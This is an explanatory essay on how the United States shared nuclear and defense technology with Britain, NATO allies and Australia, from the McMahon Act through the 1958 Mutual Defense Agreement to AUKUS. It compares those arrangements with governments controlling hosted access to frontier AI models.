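# Nuclear and defense technology sharing among close allies, from the US–UK agreement to AUKUS

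## What allies can share, and in what form

Defense technology sharing is the supply of military information, materials or equipment by one state to another. Most of it involves conventional arms, which governments sell in large numbers. Few states have nuclear technology, and even fewer share it. The United States has the longest record of doing so. Congress ended nuclear exchange with all foreign states in the McMahon Act of 1946. The United States has since kept nuclear weapons on the soil of NATO allies, starting in 1954, resumed nuclear exchange with Britain under the 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement, and agreed to transfer submarine reactors to Australia under AUKUS, its partnership with Australia and Britain. A similar problem arose with artificial intelligence in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two American AI models.

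"Sharing" covers arrangements that give allies very different powers. Britain got weapon design information that it could build from, while Belgian pilots train to drop bombs that Americans guard.

### The nuclear terms

Nuclear weapons release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In modern designs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016), chemical explosives crush a ball of uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage, in which the fission explosion fuses isotopes of hydrogen, including tritium. Designers also put tritium in the hollow centre of the first stage, where its fusion releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium. Half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, so an arsenal that relies on it needs fresh supplies.

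Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons makers typically want at least 90 percent. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. A shortage of highly enriched uranium and plutonium is the main constraint on building a bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). A supplier therefore has reason to guard the plants that make these materials at least as closely as warhead designs.

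A naval reactor uses the heat from a controlled chain reaction to drive a ship. The submarines planned for Australia will run on highly enriched uranium, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *New AUKUS agreement signed*. A submarine can therefore carry material that could be used to make a nuclear weapon, even if it carries no nuclear weapons.

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states and undertake not to make or receive nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", but their promise not to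 help with manufacture covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. On that wording, the United States may help Britain design a warhead but may not give it a finished one. Australia may have a submarine reactor, under arrangements with the international inspectors, but may not receive help to make a bomb.

### Five forms of sharing

A supplier can share five different things, and they differ in how much the recipient can do alone afterwards.

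| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do with it | Could it then build its own? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | Build, check or improve its own weapons or reactors | Yes, if it has the materials and the industry | No; it can only stop sending more |
| Materials and parts | Finish machines that it could not fully supply itself | As many as the supplies allow | Only what the recipient still has and will return |
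| A complete sealed machine | Run it for its working life | Not from the machine alone | On paper, with the recipient's cooperation |
| A weapon stationed abroad in the supplier's custody | Host it and train to deliver it | No | Yes; the supplier's own troops hold it |
| Access that can be switched off | Use it while the supplier allows | No | Yes, within hours |

The MDA covers the first two rows of the table and more. It allows the two governments to exchange classified information, materials and equipment for atomic weapons and naval reactors. The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country.

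Design information is the hardest of these to recall, even though governments write recall rights into their treaties. The AUKUS treaty, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), lets a party demand the "return or destruction" of information it has sent if another party materially breaches or terminates the agreement. The documents could be recovered or destroyed, but engineers who had worked with the drawings for ten years would still remember much of them.

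How much outside help achieves depends on what else the recipient has. In *Importing the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that "sensitive nuclear assistance" is an important determinant of which states acquire nuclear weapons. He uses the term for help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with the plants that produce it. France gave Israel such assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Israel probably had its first weapon by 1967, according to Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). Because his category combines all three kinds of help, the finding does not separate the value of design help from that of help with production plants.

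A shipment of enriched uranium can make only a limited number of weapons or reactor cores, whereas an enrichment plant keeps producing for as long as it runs. The AUKUS governments may exchange information on the design and even the manufacture of submarine reactors, but not information that is important to building or running an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Providing materials also gives the supplier continuing leverage, because it can decline to send the next batch. The MDA's provisions on physical transfers had a ten-year time limit until 2024, when the US and UK removed it and so made the whole agreement permanent.

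An ally can share a technology as a sealed machine, which the recipient can use without access to its most sensitive part. Australia is to receive nuclear fuel only inside "complete, welded Power Units", the part of the submarine where the chain reaction takes place. The Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements* adds that the units in the submarines Australia will build for itself need no refuelling during the vessel's life, so its dockyards never need to open one. Australia may not enrich or reprocess the material, alter it without British and American consent, or use fuel from any other source for naval propulsion. The three governments' agreement also lets them keep exchanging reactor information, as the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* explains. This includes some Restricted Data, the American legal class for nuclear information that is secret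 from the moment anyone produces it. Australia may therefore learn a lot about the plant around the power unit but still be unable to make the fuel.

Britain and the United States can demand the reactors back if Australia breaks its non-proliferation commitments or detonates a nuclear device. Any party can also end the agreement on one year's notice, and the others may then require the return of what they sent. But the reactors would be in Australia, and if it refused to return them, the only remedy in the text would be consultation, because the parties have ruled out every other way of settling disputes.

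### An ally that can fly the bomb but not arm it

NATO says that in its nuclear sharing, allies provide aircraft equipped to carry nuclear weapons in a conflict and crews trained for it, while the United States keeps "absolute" control and custody of the bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, estimated that about 100 American bombs were at six bases in five European countries, including Turkey.

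Some Belgian fighter pilots are trained to deliver American B61 nuclear bombs using aircraft their own air force owns. The bombs normally sit in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters, and a US Air Force squadron on the base guards and maintains them. The squadron hands them to the Belgians only if Washington directs it to. A coded lock, called a permissive action link, keeps each bomb unusable until someone enters the right code, and modern versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

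Belgium can deliver US nuclear bombs only in a war in which the United States has decided to use them. Belgian crews learn how to load, carry and release the weapons, but not how to make them. The United States can also take the bombs home, and it has withdrawn most of the nuclear weapons it once kept in Europe. The number there fell from a peak of more than 7,000 in 1971 to the roughly 100 that Kristensen and colleagues counted.

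This arrangement keeps the weapons under American control only if the guard and the lock work. In 1960 a congressional committee found that American control was in many cases more theoretical than real, and that some allies could have launched the weapons on their own. Those allies had no formal custody but in effect held usable nuclear weapons, and the discovery led to the coded locks.

If the same ally received only the drawings of the bomb, it could not use them to attack anyone this year. In ten or fifteen years, given fissile material and an industry, it might have an arsenal that the United States could not lock with a code. The drawings do less than the stationed weapon for the ally's defence now but more for its independence later, so it makes little sense to rank allies by how much they have received.

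### Access that can be switched off

The fifth form, hosted access to a frontier AI model, has no close nuclear counterpart. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable computers without the developer. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines. The user sends a question or a piece of code over a network, the model runs on those machines, and an answer comes back. The user may be a piece of software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, lists internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes data to the model, all of which stop working when access ends.

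A government can cut off allies' access to a technology within days, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would disable both models for all customers. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos earlier that month and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Under the AUKUS agreement, by contrast, a party that wants to leave must give its partners a year's notice.

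A permissive action link resembles a supplier's control over a hosted model, except that the bomb stays locked until the supplier unlocks it, while the model stays available until the supplier cuts off access. An ally that knows it does not control the bomb can plan around that, but it may come to depend on a hosted model that has always worked.

Giving an ally a model's weights is different from giving it access to the model, and American law has begun to treat the two separately. The June controls applied both to the models and to the provision of access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Weights fit none of the nuclear forms well. Like a finished machine, they can be run at once, but they can also be copied as easily as a document, so a supplier could never be sure of recovering every copy. They also do not contain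 the data and methods that produced them, so a recipient could run and adapt the model it had but would still have to work out for itself how to train the next one.

### Why a state might refuse a trusted ally

Leaks are the most obvious concern, since spies can target a shared secret in either country. To guard against this, the AUKUS agreement says that any computer system handling classified reactor information must meet the requirements of the American naval reactor programme. It also lets a supplier call for a review of the recipient's physical security whenever it has doubts.

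An ally may also pass the technology on deliberately. Pakistan, which had Chinese help with its own nuclear programme, illicitly transferred enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites this case as a reason for strict controls. The AUKUS partners may not send anything they receive to a fourth country unless all of them agree in writing.

The other reasons concern power, and Kroenig gives the fullest account of them. A state strong enough to invade another can no longer intervene there freely once the other state gets the bomb, and its threats carry less weight. This hardly applies between Washington and London. Among close allies, the advantage at stake is more often being first. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that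 tests frontier AI, could examine them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the reason given as "because they're American companies". Washington dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The supplier can also lose influence over its ally, since a state with its own arsenal needs its protector less and has less reason to follow its lead. On the recipients' side, European officials and other allies complained in June 2026 about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Finally, the spread of nuclear weapons can destabilize a region and draw a powerful state into its crises, especially when the newly armed state is an ally that the supplier has promised to defend.

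Kroenig concludes that a superpower, which can project force almost anywhere, will refuse nuclear help to other states and try to stop other suppliers from giving it. Britain fits this conclusion poorly because, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in a review of Kroenig's book, the United States essentially accepted that British work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig's definition of assistance excludes that episode. His theory does allow that a shared enemy can make a state more willing to help, but the United States shared its Cold War enemy with many states to which it gave no weapon designs.

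The reasons for refusing to share apply to every ally to some degree, but the United States gave Britain weapon designs, let several NATO allies train with bombs they could not arm, agreed to sell Australia sealed reactors, and refused other friendly states. What conditions preceded each decision, and would the same conditions lead a state to share frontier AI?

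## How the McMahon Act cut Britain off, 1943 to 1957

Britain committed itself to an atomic bomb before the United States did. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, reported how to make one from uranium, and by September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Britain then lost its lead. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. A year later they could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. By then the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists join.

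### What Roosevelt promised

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943. In Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, and the State Department's Office of the Historian notes that the United States needed British consent before using it on Japan. The agreement also let the president decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits.

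The agreement also set rules for exchanging information, which the department's atomic energy adviser later summarised (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). Members of a joint Combined Policy Committee and their immediate advisers could share all information with each other. Scientists working on the same part of the research could also exchange information fully. The weakest guarantee covered the information Britain would need most after the war, on the design, construction and operation of large plants. The agreement promised only case-by-case arrangements for sharing it, and only where these would help to finish the bomb quickly.

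In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It said that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Roosevelt died the following April, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask London for one, according to the editors' notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

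Neither leader had put these promises to his legislature. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so ratification "did not arise" in either country (Hansard, 1954). Even his War Cabinet had heard only that some agreement existed. A president can promise how his own administration will behave, but Congress can still pass a law that contradicts a promise it never approved.

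### The dispute before the Act

The American government had begun to withdraw from the partnership before Congress acted. In November 1945 President Harry Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Arneson records two American objections. Britain was a risky place for such plants because it would be badly exposed to attack in a future war. The United Nations Charter might also require the governments to register a new agreement, and the publicity could upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy.

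The committee's negotiations broke off in the spring of 1946. Attlee told Truman that Britain had given up its atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated over uranium, which benefited them, but much less in areas that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the promise of cooperation covered only basic science and that nobody had told him he was promising plant designs. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee also asked King for support, but King declined to take his side.

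In 1954 Attlee said he believed the Truman administration had been fully prepared to honour its agreements until the McMahon Act prevented it. But the telegrams of 1946 show that Truman had refused to share plant designs while the Act was still a bill.

### What the Act prohibited

Senator Brien McMahon's bill transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Its first version allowed some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Manhattan Project's Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Brown notes that the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". Truman signed the Act in August.

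The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Such data stopped being restricted only if the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm the country's defence and security.

The Act allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive uses existed. A likely reason for restricting industrial information is that producing atomic energy for industry would put any nation "within a short step" of making a bomb, in the words of a staff paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff published by the Office of the Historian. The Act's criminal penalties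 covered weapon information.

Congress never had reason to declare that safeguards existed. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, required inspections inside the Soviet Union, but Moscow would not allow them without restrictions. The plan stalled in 1947 and lapsed in 1948, according to *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016).

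A person who disclosed Restricted Data to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faced up to ten years. Courts could impose death or life imprisonment only if the offender had intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. The Act also made it a crime to export fissionable material, even to allies, or to take part in producing it abroad.

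A British physicist who went home in 1946 after working on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, might write to a former American colleague a year later to ask how the laboratory had since changed the plutonium core. The answer would be Restricted Data because it concerned the manufacture of atomic weapons. The colleague, knowing that it would help Britain's programme, could go to prison for replying. The same would apply if the physicist asked for a copy of a report he had written at Los Alamos, because the definition depended on the subject, not the author. He could use whatever he remembered, but he could not check it or learn what the Americans had discovered since.

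Section 8 of the Act let international arrangements override its rules, but only if they were made after the Act became law and were either treaties approved by the Senate or agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec and Hyde Park promises were made before the Act, and neither the Senate nor the full Congress had approved them.

### Would Congress have exempted Britain?

Churchill thought Britain had lost its place in the atomic partnership because the Quebec Agreement had been kept secret. On 8 January 1952, at the British Embassy in Washington, he showed the agreement to Senator McMahon. By Churchill's account in Hansard, McMahon replied immediately that Congress would never have passed the Act if he and his colleagues had known of the agreement.

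The remark was private, and McMahon had died by the time Churchill repeated it in April 1954, when answering Labour complaints that he had failed to get information about the hydrogen bomb from the Americans. University of Toronto's *December 1953-January 1954* recounts that Churchill also wanted Congress to relax the Act, and planned to have a history of the wartime partnership published to help persuade it. McMahon was more cautious in his public statement about the coming British test, made a few weeks after the embassy meeting by Churchill's account. He confirmed that his committee had not known of the wartime agreements when it framed the law, and said that Congress might now consider "rethinking the entire situation".

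Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and the reaction of two leading Republican senators counts against Churchill's claim. Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were "very disturbed" that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and they pressed for an end to the clause requiring it. Robert Lovett, who was Under Secretary of State during the renegotiation in late 1947, recalled this in a December 1950 discussion annexed to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. Hickenlooper knew of the wartime promises by July 1949, when the administration was considering a wider exchange with Britain, but he still called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive", according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee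 on Atomic Energy* (1949).

The senators might have been more accommodating in 1946, when relations with the Soviet Union were better, but Vandenberg already objected to sharing. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that after the Moscow foreign ministers' meeting of December 1945, he went to the White House and obtained Truman's promise to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in place. If Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement in 1946, it would also have seen the consent clause. It might have left more room for scientific exchange with Britain, but a full exemption looks unlikely, especially as the administration, which knew of the agreement, had already refused to share plant designs.

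### Uranium for information: the modus vivendi

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. By late 1947 Britain had a stock of about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme was running short. Lovett wanted to scrap the consent clause and move most of the British stock to the United States. According to a note added to the *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term Marshall Plan aid to Britain if the talks failed.

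British negotiators arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship any of the uranium stockpile. The Americans told them no part of the Western world could feel secure if a uranium shortage held back American bomb production. The negotiators went home to consult and returned ready to settle.

The resulting modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement, took effect on 7 January 1948. Britain gave up its consent right. The United States got all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for the next two years, 250 tons that were already on their way to Britain, and a claim on most of Britain's unused stock. In return, the governments agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas, including the design of natural uranium reactors. Under Secretary of State Lovett told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear policy for Congress, "We stand to learn more than we give"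 (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

The administration justified the exchange by saying it would serve American "common defense and security", the Act's test for controlling Restricted Data. Lovett's lawyers had advised him that an informal arrangement needed no Senate vote. But because the modus vivendi was informal, it could not override the Act, and its terms allowed cooperation only as far as national laws permitted. In July 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission reported that staff who had visited England thought Britain's plutonium programme was aimed at weapons, and it asked what this meant for further cooperation, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Arneson later conceded that the Americans had been more restrictive than Britain wanted.

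The loss of the consent right began to matter during the Korean War. American aircraft that might carry atomic bombs had been in Britain since 1948, and no explicit agreement governed their use. In December 1950 Attlee flew to Washington, where Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing it down would not make a man's word any better. The next day American officials drafted weaker language for the joint communiqué and treated it as the only official position. The British deleted Truman's promise from the minutes they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

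### What Fuchs and Maclean did to the talks

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain pressed the United States for complete collaboration, including on weapons. The two governments were still negotiating when Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950. Fuchs headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and had given the Soviet Union information about fission and thermonuclear bombs that he had acquired at Los Alamos. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the talks went back to square one, "where there was a deep freezer".

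Brown thinks the prospects were already small, because the United States had got what it wanted from the modus vivendi. The McMahon Act could not have kept Fuchs from learning the wartime secrets, since he had learned them inside the joint project. American citizens had also spied for Moscow. But Fuchs's arrest gave opponents in Washington a strong argument that anything the United States told Britain might reach the Soviet Union.

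Donald Maclean defected in 1951, when the talks were already frozen. He had been in charge of atomic energy at the British Embassy from 1944 to 1948. In that role he worked with the Combined Policy Committee and told it that Britain would build atomic weapons. His defection deepened American anger about British security. Holmes argues that Britain tightened its security checks on officials partly to convince Washington that it could protect American secrets.

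### Small openings, 1951 to 1955

Congress first relaxed the law in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which let the Commission share certain Restricted Data with other nations, on subjects such as refining uranium and developing reactors, if the president approved the arrangement and the Joint Committee had been notified. The law still prohibited sharing information on weapon design. Churchill told the Commons in April 1954 that Britain and the United States were exchanging civil information in a limited field but had no agreement on the design or production of weapons.

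The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and opened nuclear power to private companies under licence. It kept the general ban on exchanging Restricted Data but allowed exceptions for allies. The president could authorise the Defense Department to give an ally the information it needed to make defence plans, train its forces to use atomic weapons or defend against them, and assess an enemy's ability to use them. The president had to find that sharing the information would not create an "unreasonable risk", and the ally had to be making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. The ally could learn a weapon's size, weight, yield and effects, but not the design of its nuclear parts.

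In June 1955 Britain and the United States signed an agreement that put these exceptions into practice. British air force planners could now learn how much American bombs weighed and how much damage they would do, but British weapon designers still could not learn how the bombs worked. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans because British bombers that could carry atomic weapons were coming into service. The Suez crisis, in which Washington opposed a British and French attack on Egypt, interrupted these contacts until early 1957.

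### What denial achieved

A small group of British ministers secretly approved a bomb programme in January 1947. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told them that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The McMahon Act strengthened his case, but Britain might well have built a bomb without it, since it had begun contingency planning for plutonium production in September 1945, eleven months before the Act became law. Britain tested a plutonium device in Australia in October 1952.

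Britain had uranium, an industrial base and scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, so the McMahon Act did not stop it from building a bomb. The Act probably delayed the bomb and made it more expensive, since Britain had to work out for itself how to build and run the plants, but nobody can say by how much.

The Americans kept their lead in hydrogen bombs longer, setting off their first thermonuclear explosion a month after Britain's first atomic test. Churchill told the Commons that the first authoritative account of the results came in February 1954, in a Chicago speech by Sterling Cole, then chairman of the Joint Committee, and that some of its facts had astonished him. That July he recommended that Britain develop a hydrogen bomb. In 1958 Congress made substantial progress in nuclear weapons a condition for receiving design information, and Britain could meet it because it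 had gone ahead without American help.

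## The 1958 US–UK agreement: exchange with an ally that had its own bomb

The Suez crisis brought down Prime Minister Anthony Eden, who resigned in January 1957, and his successor, Harold Macmillan, had to repair relations with Washington. President Dwight Eisenhower made this easier by moving, within two weeks of Eden's resignation, to invite Macmillan to a conference, and they met in Bermuda in March. Eisenhower also proposed to base some American intermediate-range missiles in Britain, because they could reach the Soviet Union from there.

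Eisenhower called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation", but he could not change it without the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In June 1956 his administration agreed to give Britain information about submarine reactors, relying on the attorney general's opinion that the 1954 Act allowed it. The committee disputed this and doubted that British security was good enough. With an election coming, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. Britain had been a nuclear power for nearly four years by then, but that and the president's support were not enough to reopen the exchange.

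### Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans had relied on their technological lead for safety, and the launch showed that they might be behind in rocketry. Six days later Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that their countries pool their resources. That same day a reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for British bombs, caught fire. Macmillan feared that opponents in Congress would use the accident to argue against sharing with Britain. He had spare copies of the accident report destroyed, along with the printers' type.

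Eisenhower and Macmillan met in Washington later that month and issued a declaration on the interdependence of allies. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. He told Macmillan that about four applications of atomic energy were too secret to share unless the Soviets already knew of them, and he thought the Soviets knew of two.

Eisenhower made his promise before Britain had a hydrogen bomb that worked as intended. British tests in the Pacific in May and June 1957 had given disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and historians have argued over whether Britain was bluffing about its progress. The first full success came on 8 November, two weeks after the Washington declaration. A test in April 1958 drew most of its energy from fusion. Both successes came too late to explain the president's decision, but in time to influence Congress.

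Nuclear scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers in both countries had also wanted closer cooperation for years. William Penney, who ran Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, often dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues when he visited America and reportedly learned a good deal from them. These scientists and officials later helped choose the subjects for exchange. It is hard to judge how much they contributed to the change in the law, because the Americans had good reason to write nothing down and the evidence comes largely from what British participants remembered decades later.

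### The substantial progress test

Eisenhower wanted freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the Joint Committee would agree to give away hydrogen bomb secrets. He advised keeping the bill vague enough to give the president the authority he needed without alarming the committee. Strauss had opposed sharing with Britain in 1949, but he changed his mind during talks with Edwin Plowden, his British counterpart.

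The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Amending the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) records the hearings its subcommittee held on twelve days between 29 January and 28 May. Members pressed the Pentagon's witnesses on whether the changes would help more countries get nuclear weapons. Congress then limited the most sensitive exchanges to allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Eisenhower signed the amendments on 2 July 1958.

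The test applied to information that would improve an ally's ability to design, develop or make nuclear weapons. It also applied to non-nuclear parts of weapons and to nuclear material for use in them. An ally that failed the test could still receive information for planning and training.

The law did not define "substantial progress", but the committee explained it in its report on the bill, Senate Report 1654, included in the US Congress's *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958). An ally had to be able to make a variety of atomic weapons by itself, which required much more than theoretical knowledge or a few test explosions. It also had to have built and run weapons laboratories, factories and a test site, with trained staff for each.

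Britain could meet that description in July 1958. It had a weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, its own plutonium reactors, test sites in Australia and the Pacific, and a stockpile of bombs. Canada had belonged to the wartime partnership but had not built a weapon, so it did not qualify. France did not test a bomb until February 1960.

Although France had exploded four nuclear devices by the time it signed its own agreement with the United States in July 1961, President John F. Kennedy told Congress that the terms were essentially the same as those for other NATO allies. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) lists these allies as West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had its own bomb.

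| What the United States could share | Britain, from 1959 | France, from 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Information for war plans, training, judging an enemy's forces and fitting weapons to aircraft or missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Information to improve the ally's own weapon designs | Yes | No |
| Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves | Yes | No |
| Other non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, for training | Yes | Yes, unless they would significantly help France to design or make weapons |
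| Plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons | Yes | No |

Congress could also block a military agreement. Under the 1958 rules, each one had to wait sixty days before taking effect (thirty during 1958), and the two houses could stop it by a joint vote. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, some House members asked how they would learn what was in such agreements. The Joint Committee promised to report as fully as security allowed. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, which Congress had never approved, these agreements went before Congress, but most members still had to rely on the committee's eighteen members to read the secret parts.

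### Why denial had lost its value, and what the test rewarded

Supporters of sharing could argue that withholding information from Britain no longer achieved much, because it could not keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power and the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb. Fuchs's spying had damaged Britain's case in 1950, but by 1958 the committee was less worried about British security, since the Soviets seemed to be ahead. Without sharing, both countries were also paying to solve the same problems.

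Britain also wanted American designs because a halt to nuclear testing looked likely, and with proven designs it would need fewer tests of its own. Britain wanted the weights, dimensions and firing sequences of American weapons as well, so that its bombers could carry them.

The argument for sharing was weaker for some secrets. The United States was still several years ahead of Britain in hydrogen bombs, and a leak from Aldermaston might have given Soviet designers new information. Withholding information from Britain still had some value in 1958, but much less than in 1946.

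The substantial progress test awkwardly favored allies that had ignored America's wish to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An ally that had built its own arsenal could get designs, while one without weapons could get only training data. Other governments could conclude, as some British officials had early on, that building a bomb would help them get American cooperation. Britain had meant its tests in Australia partly to show Washington that it was determined to be an independent nuclear power.

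The high threshold limited this incentive. An ally had to pay for laboratories, factories and a test site before it could receive any design information, so it could not use American help to avoid the hardest part. If Congress had dropped this requirement, the United States could have given designs to allies with no weapons, which would have spread nuclear weapons more directly. Nobody has shown that the 1958 law persuaded another country to build a bomb, and France had started its weapons programme before the law passed.

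### What the two governments agreed

US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the British diplomat Samuel Hood signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendments became law. It took effect on 4 August. The two governments amended it piecemeal for decades, and in 2004 Britain declined to give campaigners an official up-to-date text. Butler (2004), in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, introduced an unofficial version compiled from American sources.

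The preamble records that both countries have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Article I applies the two conditions of the 1954 Act to all cooperation, in both directions. The recipient must contribute to a shared defence arrangement, which in practice means NATO, and the cooperation must not pose an "unreasonable risk" to the supplier.

The first part of Article II covers information on defence plans, training, assessments of enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors, and the two governments decide jointly what is necessary. The second part covers weapon design and manufacture, and the supplier consults the recipient but decides alone whether the recipient needs the information. If British weapon designers at Aldermaston asked for data on a new American detonator, the US government would have to discuss the request. But if it concluded that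 Britain did not need the data to improve its weapons, the treaty would not oblige it to send them.

Article III provided for the sale of one submarine reactor to Britain. In May 1959 the governments added Article III bis, which allowed the United States to supply non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons for training and readiness, as well as plutonium, enriched uranium and other materials for British weapons. Britain could send nuclear materials and equipment in return. These transfers had an end date, which the two governments had to keep extending.

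Under Article IV, the supplier does not guarantee that what it sends is accurate, complete or suitable, so Britain bore the risk when its designers relied on American drawings. Article V prohibits either country from transferring a complete atomic weapon to the other. It also limits the use of shared information and equipment to defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless the two agree otherwise.

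Under Article VI, neither country may let its protection of classified material fall below the standard in force when the treaty began. The supplier can also specify which categories of people in the recipient country may see a document, and how widely officials there may circulate it. An American condition could therefore determine which British scientists worked on a problem.

Under Article IX, if a British government scientist used classified American information to invent something, Britain had to give the United States the American patent rights but kept a free licence for its own government's purposes. The same applied in reverse. Later exchanges could therefore benefit the supplier as well as the recipient.

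The treaty has no general end date, and both governments must agree to terminate it. But under the original Article XII, either could end the exchange of information on one year's notice, so Britain had no permanent right to new information, though it could keep what it had already learned.

### The first meetings

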